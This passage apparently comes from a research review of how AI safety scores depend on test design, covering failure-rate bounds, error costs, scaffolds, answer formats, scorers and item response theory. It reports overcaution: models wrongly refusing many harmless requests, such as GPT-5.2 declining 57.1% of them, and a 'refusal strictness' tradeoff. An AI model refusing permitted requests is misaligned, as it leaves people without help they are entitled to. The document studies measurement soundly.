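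A small gap in coverage can cancel out the benefit of a very large sample. Suppose one patient message in 1,000 is of a kind that the test never included. The model could fail on all of those messages, so even after 300,000 clean trials the auditor can only claim that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the rate implied by the table. Testing a few hundred messages of the missing kind would change this limit far more than testing another million prompts from the same source, which would barely affect it.

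More sophisticated statistics have the same limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method that lets testers check results as they come in and stop once an upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure falls below a chosen threshold. The method works for any distribution of test inputs, but its guarantee applies only to that distribution, so someone still has to argue that the distribution resembles real use.

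Nobody knows how often real users would send hostile prompts, so passing every one in a test gives no direct estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. But if the auditor has good reason to believe that the model fails more often on hostile prompts than on ordinary ones, the 3/*n* bound is a cautious estimate for ordinary use.

Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing alone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this point to work by Littlewood and Strigini in 1993. A clinic can reduce the testing needed by adding a safeguard. If a nurse reads every reply and catches 99% of the dangerous ones, the model can give a dangerous reply to 1 in 1,000 messages, and only 1 in 100,000 messages will result in one reaching a patient. Showing this takes 3,000 trials of the model without a failure, plus evidence about the nurse, such as catching all of 300 dangerous replies that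 the auditor planted. The nurse may be less alert on an ordinary day, when almost every reply is fine, so the planted replies should be about as rare as real dangerous ones.

### When one kind of error costs more

Stakes also affect which system is better. Suppose an auditor tests two systems on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent. System X has a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.05. System Y's rates are 0.95 and 0.25. The last column shows a system that never flags anything.

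| | System X | System Y | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed | 30 | 5 | 100 |
| False alarms | 45 | 225 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 77.0% | 90.0% |
| Total cost if a miss costs as much as a false alarm | 75 | 230 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms | 645 | 325 | 2,000 |

X is better when the two errors are equally harmful. Y avoids 25 misses but adds 180 false alarms, so it becomes better once a miss is more than 180/25 = 7.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. The shop would probably choose X, and the clinic Y.

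The break-even point of 7.2 depends on the share of messages that are urgent. It is the difference in false positive rates divided by the difference in true positive rates, multiplied by the number of non-urgent messages per urgent one, which here is 0.20/0.25 × 9. If only 10 messages in 1,000 were urgent, it would be 0.8 × 99 = 79.2, and a clinic that considers one miss as bad as 20 false alarms should choose X after all. An auditor therefore needs to know the base rate as well as the stakes.

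Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, counts missed cases and false alarms equally. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could score about as well. A missed melanoma can leave a patient untreated, whereas a false alarm leads to anxiety and an unnecessary examination.

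Higher stakes don't always favour the more sensitive system. If the positives were suspected fraudsters and the operator cut off their benefits automatically, a false alarm could do more harm than a miss, and X would be the safer choice. Staff time matters too, because Y flags 320 messages for the clinic to read and X flags 115. If staff can read only 150, some of the urgent messages that Y flags will go unread.

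Someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that any such exchange rate is ethically controversial, because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system. But a clinic that reports accuracy instead of choosing a rate is in effect counting one missed case as equal to one false alarm.

### Moving the pass mark or changing the metric

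Someone who wants to keep a fixed metric could reply that regulators need to change only the pass mark. They could keep the advantages of a fixed test by using the same metric in every tier and requiring a better score where the stakes are higher.

Keeping the same metric and tightening the pass mark works when the same error matters in both uses and only the tolerance for it differs. The shop could require a true positive rate of at least 0.70 and the clinic at least 0.95, with a separate limit on false alarms so that a system can't pass by flagging everything. Both could also measure the rate of harmful replies, with an upper bound of 1 in 100 for the shop and 1 in 100,000 for the clinic. The shop's test messages would count towards the clinic's total if they resembled what patients write.

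Showing that a system meets the stricter pass mark usually takes more data, though. Y found 95 of 100 urgent messages, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from about 0.89 to 0.98, so the clinic can't yet conclude that Y meets its standard.

Raising the pass mark can backfire when the metric combines errors that differ in seriousness. Suppose the shop accepts any system with at least 75% accuracy, and the clinic cautiously raises this to 90%. Y then fails. X still passes, although it misses 30 of every 100 urgent messages, and the system that flags nothing passes too.

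One compromise is to fix the formula but let the weights vary, for example by adding up false alarms and misses and weighting misses differently for each use. The weights should be easy to interpret. The F-score, a common alternative, combines the true positive rate with the positive predictive value and has a parameter for their relative importance, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this parameter has a non-linear effect. F2, the version meant to favour the true positive rate, still puts X slightly ahead of Y, at 0.68 to 0.66. Publishing the separate error counts, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest for metrics in general, is safer because the next user can then apply their own weights.

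If an audit never measured the harm that matters in the new use, no weighting of its results will help. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose treating every audit as an estimate of the risk that a system violates some constraint. The statistics could then be similar in every tier, but Vadlamani et al. think the constraints may have to be specific to each domain, as they already are in financial and environmental law.

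An auditor might score a general chatbot by how often it refuses dangerous requests. For a medical assistant, that refusal rate would miss other ways it can do harm, such as giving a wrong dose in answer to an innocent question or failing to tell someone to call an ambulance. Raising the pass mark to 100% could make things worse, because an assistant that refused every question about overdoses would pass but would not help a patient who had accidentally taken a double dose.

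## Experiments that change how a safety test is given

Every refusal rate or bias score comes from a particular procedure. The tester chooses a question format, sends the questions to the model directly or through other software, and chooses a scorer to grade the replies. A new deployment can change each of these steps, even if the model and the harm being tested stay the same. Two sets of experiments from 2026 kept the models and questions fixed and varied the procedure. Three statistical studies from the same year compared scores across dozens of models to see what the tests have in common.

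### The same models inside different software

Companies often run a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls tools or combines several calls to the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores carry over from the bare model to the scaffolded one. The experiment covered six models in their February 2026 versions: Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data. The questions came from four benchmarks:

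- BBQ supplied 800 multiple-choice questions about social groups. In about half of them the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the safe choice is to say so.
- TruthfulQA supplied 817 multiple-choice questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods.
- A sycophancy test supplied 500 questions in which a user describes their views and then asks for an opinion. A response counts as safe if it doesn't simply side with the user.
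- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras treated as one benchmark, supplied 125 dangerous requests that a model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should answer.

Each model answered these questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first draft for bias, sycophancy, falsehood or danger, and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer one each, and a final call combines the answers. After Gringras removed faulty records, 60,112 scored runs remained.

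| | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 75.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 68.6% |
| Change in percentage points | | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| Number needed to harm | | 133 | 119 | 14 |

The number needed to harm, a measure from medicine, is one divided by the increase in risk. A drop of 7.3 points gives 1/0.073, or about 14, so map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe response for every 14 test questions. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 6.4 to 8.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

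The number needed to harm of 14 depends on the mix of questions, so it is not a forecast of one extra failure for every 14 customers. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and the BBQ score by about 8, hardly changed the average sycophancy score, and raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by about 8. TruthfulQA and BBQ have the most questions, so they affect the average most. If all four benchmarks counted equally, the drop would be about 5 points and the number needed to harm about 20.

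Even the improvement on XSTest and OR-Bench can come with a loss of safety. Three quarters of those questions are harmless, so a scaffold can raise the score by making a model refuse less often. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of the harmless requests when Gringras asked them directly and 37.1% under map-reduce. But Llama 4's refusals of dangerous requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

For the other two scaffolds, the average score did carry over. Gringras decided in advance that a change of less than 2 points would be too small to matter to a deployment decision, then found that the 90% confidence interval for each scaffold's change was entirely within that margin. This is better evidence than failing to find a difference, which could just mean the experiment was too small.

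Scores on some benchmarks changed by more than the average, though. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, while ReAct lowered the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 5.2 points. When each of these two scaffolds was compared with direct use one benchmark at a time, only four of the eight comparisons met the 2-point standard.

Most of the BBQ loss came from questions whose passage contains the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% with the critic. A follow-up experiment suggests that this drop came from the critic's instructions more than from the number of model calls. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With neutral instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every model. With instructions to look hard for bias, it fell for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points,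 and they more often said that answerable questions couldn't be answered. An auditor who knows only that a product uses "a chain with a safety reviewer" therefore can't predict its score.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Desai and colleagues give this example of a BBQ question: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are "not answerable", "John" and "Maria". Under map-reduce, a worker might receive only "Which of the two is strong?", with no indication that "not answerable" is an acceptable reply. The prompt for the final call includes the original question and its options, but it also includes the workers' answers, which may already be "John".

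Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold to check how often this happens. Markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

Gringras then built a version that gave every worker the options and told it to consider them. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, this recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss. Missing options seem to explain much of the drop for most models, but the new version also changed the workers' instructions, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of restoring the options. Long reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop, because when Gringras asked five models to reason step by step without splitting the question, their scores changed by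 −0.4 to +5.5 points.

How much the drop matters for safety is debatable. Real users rarely send multiple-choice questions, so the map-reduce scaffold may have broken the test without making the model less safe. Gringras partly agrees, writing that the drop is real for anyone who runs these benchmarks this way but doesn't straightforwardly show weaker safety. But a scaffold that loses answer options could also lose a patient's mention of an allergy, which the experiment didn't test.

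The result also depends on how the engineer builds the scaffold. Gringras tried a map-reduce chain from LangChain, a commercial toolkit, in which the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, accuracy fell by 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's own version. Fifty questions are too few for a precise comparison, but they are enough to show that an auditor can tell little about the risk from the label "map-reduce". Logging what each worker receives is more informative and takes little effort.

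Gringras lists several other limits. The scaffolds were simple and had no access to outside documents or the web. The experiment measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal as stand-ins for safety, and did not test for deception or help with weapons. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points, still far outside the margin, but no independent team has yet repeated the work with its own software.

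### The same questions without answer options

The map-reduce result led Gringras to test the effect of answer options directly. Five of the models answered 220 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. This time, every call included the whole question. The table gives the share of safe or correct responses.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference in points |
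|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models looked safer but less knowledgeable without the options. No single correction would turn one kind of score into the other, because the difference varies in size and direction.

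Differences of this size can change the result of an audit. On BBQ, GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% with answer options and 99.2% without, and Llama 4 scored 94.2% and 97.5%. If the pass mark were 95%, both models would fail with options and pass without them. The format can also change how models rank. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but Opus led on the open questions, with 75.0% against 60.0%.

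These differences may come from the grading as well as the question format. A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but a judge model had to grade the open answers and may have been more lenient. A language model rechecked 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no lenient grades, but no person regraded them. Some samples were also small. For the ten questions about AI facts, the confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points, which is too wide to rule out an effect of format.

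The combined effect of format and scorer still matters to an auditor, because changing the format usually changes the scorer too. Most chatbots and assistants answer open questions, so an auditor needs some evidence linking a multiple-choice score to open answers before using it to support a claim about those answers.

Desai and colleagues found a related problem by accident when they compared their model rankings with those of HELM, a large public evaluation run by Stanford University, on 14 shared benchmarks. The rankings agreed well on ten of them, with an average correlation of 0.74. The average correlation was only 0.25 on the other four, where the model writes its answer freely and a program looks for an exact match. HELM shows models a few solved examples first, and Desai and colleagues did not, so the models probably formatted their answers differently. The researchers dropped the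 four benchmarks from their analysis.

### The same answers under different scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) varied the scorer and the prompts independently. They used five benchmarks of harmful requests: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. Each has its own prompts and scorer, but all five draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to agree. Thirteen open models each answered every prompt once, and all five scorers graded every answer, which makes 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Because the scorers graded the same answers, any disagreement between them comes from the grading.

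The prompts from ForbiddenQuestions show how far the scorers can differ:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer to the question | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a written policy | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.12 |

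If a regulator allowed an unsafe rate of at most 0.20, the average model here would pass with the JailbreakBench scorer and fail with the other four, even though the models' behaviour is the same in every row.

Across the whole experiment, a model's unsafe rate varied more when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the scorer (median standard deviation 0.155) than when they changed the prompt set (0.099). But the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. It is safer to conclude that the scorer matters about as much as the prompts. A report that names the prompts but not the judge model, rubric and threshold therefore leaves out a large part of the metric.

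When the prompts changed, the JailbreakBench scorer's results varied least, with a standard deviation of 0.056, and StrongREJECT's varied most, with 0.142. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the steadier results to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. Part of the steadiness may be arithmetic, since a scorer that rarely marks anything unsafe has little room to vary.

Agreement between scorers also depends on the prompts. Scorers disagreed most about answers to prompts from HarmEval, whose designers used the Perspective API to select for toxic wording. They disagreed least about answers to prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose designers chose requests with specific answers. Many of the disputed answers are borderline. For example, a model may decline to help someone get personal details over the phone but then explain how such scams work. One scorer counts the explanation as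 harmful, while another counts an answer as harmful only if it gives step-by-step instructions.

Simpler scorers can make cruder errors. Gringras compared a judge model with a program that recognises refusals by keywords, and found that the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The keyword program flagged 39.3% of worker calls as leaking harmful information, while the judge model flagged 4.4%. In a separate test of commercial scaffolds, one product seemed to beat another by 48 points, partly because the scoring program read the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Fixing this cut the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the mistake by reading the raw outputs, after the planned robustness checks had missed it.

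The models in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study are small by current standards, with only 7 to 9 billion parameters in the four standard ones, and the judges were older off-the-shelf models. Each scorer also combines a judge, a rubric, a scale and a threshold, and the study doesn't isolate which of these causes the differences. Larger models with better judges might agree more closely, but it would take a similar test to show that.

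### Which rankings survive

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models from 1, the least safe, to 13, the safest, which removes the effect of how harsh a scorer is overall. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely separates the models. The best and worst models mostly kept their places. Google's Gemma 2 stayed between 11th and 13th in every condition, and two models whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse stayed between 1st and 4th. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One model adapted for finance moved across nine positions, and a medical model called Meditron3 moved across six. A fixed benchmark may therefore be enough to reject an obviously unsafe model, but more than one is needed to choose between two specialised models with similar scores, which are often the models a bank or hospital would consider.

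A scaffold can also change how models rank. Gringras found that on the sycophancy questions, a map-reduce scaffold cut Opus 4.6's rate of safe responses by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, but raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across five models was only 0.4 points, so an auditor who relied on it would badly misjudge the scaffold's effect on both models.

Gringras offers a possible explanation. When a model splits up a question, it sometimes copies the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this for about half of the questions and gave a safe final response to only 18.7% of those, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 did it for about a quarter, so most of its workers answered sub-questions that left out the user's views. Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results, and the questions that lead a model to copy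 opinions may be harder for other reasons, so it doesn't prove that the copying caused the difference.

Generalizability theory offers a way to measure how much a model's average score depends on the tests that someone happened to choose. Lee Cronbach, one of the psychologists behind the 1955 remark on validating inferences, set it out with three colleagues in 1972. It splits the differences between scores into parts. Let *V* be the variance between models that would remain if one could average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds of interest. Let *E* be the extra variance between the models' averages that comes from having used only these few. The generalizability coefficient is

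*G* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

If *G* is 1, the choice of tests doesn't affect the comparison. If it is 0, the differences between the models' averages come entirely from that choice. *G* is also roughly the correlation to expect between these averages and those a second tester would get using the same number of other benchmarks and scaffolds.

In Gringras's data, *G* is 0.251, so *E* is about three times as large as *V*. Most of *E* comes from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. The 95% confidence interval for *G* runs from 0.000 to 0.879 because the calculation uses only five models. It excludes Gemini 3 Pro, which lacked sycophancy results. The data are consistent with an average score that is useless for comparing models, but also with a very good one. The result therefore doesn't prove that a single safety score is meaningless, but approving models on the basis of one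 would require better evidence.

Adding benchmarks and scaffolds should help because it reduces *E*. Gringras estimates that *G* would rise to 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Without the sycophancy questions, the estimate of *G* for the existing data is 0.58.

Some papers, including Khan and Hadfield-Menell's, cite Gringras for a coefficient near zero. That value comes from an earlier version of the study. In the October 2026 version, Gringras gets 0.00 only after adding back the faulty records that the main analysis excludes.

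### Whether tests with the same label agree

Auditors who move from one benchmark to another often rely on category labels, treating two "privacy" scores as interchangeable because they share a name. The multitrait-multimethod test, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, can check whether such scores measure the same trait. It requires several traits, each measured by several methods. Scores for the same trait from different methods should agree more closely than scores for different traits from the same method. If they don't, the scores may reflect the method more than the trait.

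Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated each category of harm as a trait and each benchmark as a method. The table shows how closely the rankings of the 13 models agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
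| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment or violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first four categories pass, but by margins too small to establish firmly with 13 models. The size of the numbers in the middle column is more useful. Benchmarks rank models in much the same order for fraud, malware and other concrete harms, so switching benchmarks usually wouldn't change a comparison between models. Switching could easily change the result for privacy, political campaigning and hate. Whether a reply about surveillance or an election is harmful depends more on context, and each benchmark seems to use a different threshold.

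Even the high correlations need some caution, because three of the 13 models were modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Such models comply with almost any request, which raises the correlations in every category. The correlations might be lower among ordinary commercial models.

Desai and colleagues asked a similar question about many more benchmarks. They had already found that safety benchmarks on the same subject agreed only weakly, and then tested whether the scoring format explained the pattern better. They analysed 48 of their 56 benchmarks after dropping those with too little variation or unreliable formats. For this part, they sorted tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal into multiple choice, exact match and grading by a judge model. Two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if they shared a subject, but sharing a format had about twice the effect. When they compared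 only judge-graded benchmarks with all the others, the effect of the subject disappeared. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the judge-graded refusal tests.

Test design also affects bias results. A benchmark's questions about gender ranked models more like its own questions about race than like another benchmark's questions about gender. An auditor who wants to confirm a finding of gender bias should therefore use a second test with a different design, since two similar tests may agree because they share a flaw.

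One bias test in this study raises the base-rate problem again. In DecodingTrust-Fair, the model receives a person's age, education, race and sex, and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000. The score is the gap in positive predictions between groups. Model rankings on this test match rankings on knowledge tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge of existing inequality may predict larger gaps. A user who wants accurate estimates and one who wants equal treatment could interpret the same score in opposite ways.

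Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024 and got similar results, so evidence about which benchmarks agree may stay useful after the models go out of date. The study covers only single-turn tests in English or Latin characters, and the researchers assigned many of the subject labels themselves.

### What refusal benchmarks have in common

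Item response theory takes the analysis down to single questions. Psychologists developed it for exams, where a total score treats an easy question and a hard one alike. The common two-parameter version gives each test-taker an ability, *θ*, and gives each question a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*. The probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Discrimination determines how fast it rises as ability increases. If the ability is one unit above the difficulty, the probability is 88% for a question with *a* = 2, but only 62% for one with *a* = 0.5. The first question is much better at separating strong test-takers from weak ones. A computer estimates all these numbers together from a table of who got which question right. For a safety test, the test-takers are models and a safe response counts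 as correct, so "ability" means a tendency to give the responses that the benchmark rewards.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain why some abilities rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

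They call the largest factor refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which reward refusing harmful requests, are at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89) and badly on OR-Bench-Hard (around −0.7). Desai and colleagues found the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in a different set of models.

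A high score on such a benchmark can therefore mean that a model recognises danger well, or that it refuses many requests whether or not they are harmful. An average over all eight would count strictness several times in one direction and once in the other, so it would depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the evaluator included. As with missed cases and false alarms, it is safer to report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

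The second factor is truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to strictness. The third, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call "contextual harm", rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks whose scorer just looks for set phrases. It could therefore partly reflect that shared scorer rather than contextual harm, which would fit Desai and colleagues' result on formats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their data can't clearly settle whether there are two factors or three, and that the names only summarise which benchmarks go together.

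Knowing which questions are informative also makes testing cheaper. For several benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score, at 1 to 3% of the usual cost. Tests of 40 questions could distinguish 99.5% of all pairs of models on at least one benchmark. An auditor could run such a test every week to check that a service's model still behaves like the audited one. The test can't show that the benchmark suits the service, and it would need to be recalibrated for a new setting, such as another language.

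The method can also reveal mistakes in a benchmark's answer key. If stronger models are less likely to give the "correct" answer to a question, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in the responses of 114 models to seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key according to a panel of strong models. Some of the errors came with questions copied from older benchmarks, so reusing test data can spread its mistakes. Most of these questions concern mathematics, general knowledge or the quality of replies, and only a few concern safety.

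### When one score mixes several behaviours

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, the part of Stanford's evaluation that combines five sets of safety tests into one number. Four seem to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. On three of those, the average model passes between 92% and 94% of the questions. Those three may still catch an unusually weak model, but they can no longer separate current models from each other. That leaves HarmBench, where the average is 67%, to separate them.

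Stewart and colleagues then tested whether HarmBench measures a single ability. The benchmark contains direct requests for help with something harmful, requests with a longer piece of context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They took the results of 81 AI models on 398 questions, hid a fifth of them, fitted item response models to the rest, and compared how well each one predicted the hidden results. The best model with a single ability typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72%. A model with a separate ability for each kind of request raised this to about 77% and predicted better in every repetition.

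Copyright questions differed most clearly from the rest. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a song or a book depends largely on what the model memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it recognises a dangerous request. Without the copyright questions, separating direct from contextual requests still helped, but only slightly. So a HarmBench score is a reasonable summary for someone who cares about all three behaviours in roughly the proportions HarmBench uses. A clinic that wants to know whether a model will refuse to help with a poisoning should leave the copyright questions out.

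A second test, for differential item functioning, checks whether a question works the same way for different groups. Suppose a mathematics exam includes a problem about cricket scores. Pupils who know the game may do better on it than equally good mathematicians who don't. To detect this, the examiner compares only pupils with the same overall ability, because a difference between the groups' averages could just mean that one group is better at mathematics. If the matched pupils still differ by group on one question, this suggests that the question depends on something besides mathematics.

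Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic in this way. When they matched the models on a single HarmBench ability, 13 questions worked differently for the two companies' models, but only one did when they scored the three kinds of request separately and matched the models on each. Combining different behaviours into one score can make questions appear to work differently. For example, two models can have the same total even though one is strict about copyright and lax about dangerous requests, while the other is the reverse. Matching on the total treats them as equal, so nearly every question then seems to favour one of them.

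Two groups of models can have different average scores even when each question works the same way for both. Commercial models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and open models averaged 0.507, but no question worked differently for the two groups after matching.

The drop from 13 flags to one doesn't prove that the companies' models are alike. As Stewart and colleagues note, the separate ability estimates use the same questions that are being tested, so they can absorb a real difference between companies on one kind of request. The groups are small, and models from the same company share much of their training, so they aren't independent observations. All the scores come from two judge models, and a response counted as safe only if both gave it full marks. HarmBench's original scorer might give different results.

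An auditor can use the same test for invariance testing when moving a set of questions to a new context. To check a Hindi translation of an English refusal test, for example, the auditor could give both versions to many models and look for questions that become easier or harder relative to the rest. Those questions would need a new translation or a new scorer, and the others could stay. The auditor would need each model's result on every question in both languages, so an average score from the original audit wouldn't be enough.

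## Experiments that change the user or the task

A safety score can change when a tester runs the same questions through different software or has a different judge grade the answers. A new deployment also brings different users, with different goals and circumstances. Researchers have tested these changes too, mostly by keeping the questions or the answers fixed and varying one part of the situation.

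### Bias tests and writing tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked in *Bias in Language Models* whether standard bias tests can show which model will write the least biased text. They studied gender and occupation, a common subject for such tests. In WinoBias, a model reads a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and identifies who "he" is. The score compares the model's confidence in the correct answer when the pronoun fits a stereotype and when it doesn't. In another test, the model continues a fragment such as "accountant is", and the tester compares the probabilities it assigns to male and female words.

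Lum and colleagues then gave the models three writing tasks: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a profile of an imaginary product user, and a short text for someone learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 versions of each text for each of 40 occupations. A program classified each text as being about a man or a woman by counting pronouns, so the results didn't depend on a judge model.

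Three formulas applied to both the tests and the writing:

- Stereotype is how much more often the model follows the stereotype for an occupation than goes against it.
- Neutrality is the size of the gap between the male and female shares, averaged over occupations.
- Skew is the same gap with its sign kept, so it shows whether the model favours men or women overall.

A model that made every nurse a woman and every builder a man would have a skew of zero across those two jobs but the worst possible neutrality score.

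Lum and colleagues checked whether the least biased model on a standard test was also the least biased in the writing tasks. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three standard measures. In the writing tasks, it came first in only two of nine comparisons (three formulas for each of three tasks), while a model picked at random would come first in three on average. Four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar pattern. The writing tasks also disagreed with each other, so a company that needed user profiles couldn't have relied on a test with bedtime stories.

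Seven models are too few to show that the standard tests are useless. If the nine comparisons were independent, choosing at random would produce two or fewer matches about 38% of the time. A test that picked the right model half the time would produce two or fewer about 9% of the time, and a test that was right two thirds of the time would do so less than 1% of the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very good test than against a mediocre one. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because all nine comparisons involve the same three models and the same predicted winner. Counting winners also ignores the size of the differences. If the three models were almost equally biased, choosing the wrong one would do little harm. The study does show that auditors need evidence that a pronoun test's results correspond to results in story writing before they use the test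 to approve a story-writing product.

### The same stereotypes in another year or for another audience

The tests and writing tasks differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused the disagreement. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) varied the details separately. It gave the model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option from StereoSet and asked which one "most people would consider typical". An added premise specified a country, a year, a style of conversation such as gossip or a direct statement, and an audience similar or dissimilar to the speaker. The model answered with a number, so again there was no judge.

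Six models answered 50 items in 360 contexts each. In a second version, eight models answered 4,229 items in 72 contexts, plus two baselines. Basu and Chakraborty count 13 models, but their list of completed runs contains 12 different ones.

On the 50 items, setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share of stereotyped choices by 3 to 9 percentage points, though the increase could be chance for two of the six models. On the full set, the increase was 2 to 8 points and statistically significant for all eight models. Gossip raised the share by 1 to 7 points on the 50 items, but on the full set it lowered the share slightly for several Llama, Mistral and Nemotron models.

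The audience barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's stereotype rate but changed DeepSeek V3.2's substantially. Each of the two audience types appears in half of the contexts, so a model's average rate and the gap between the types give the rate for each type.

| Model | Stereotyped choices, similar audience | Stereotyped choices, dissimilar audience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Grok 4.1 | 72% | 84% |
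| Qwen3-235B | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 71% | 74% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64% | 77% |

DeepSeek has the lowest rate with a similar audience and the third-highest with a dissimilar one. An auditor who tested only one kind of audience could recommend the wrong model for the other. These large gaps still need confirmation. Grok's 12-point gap on the 50 items disappeared for the same type of question on the full set, and the larger run did not include DeepSeek.

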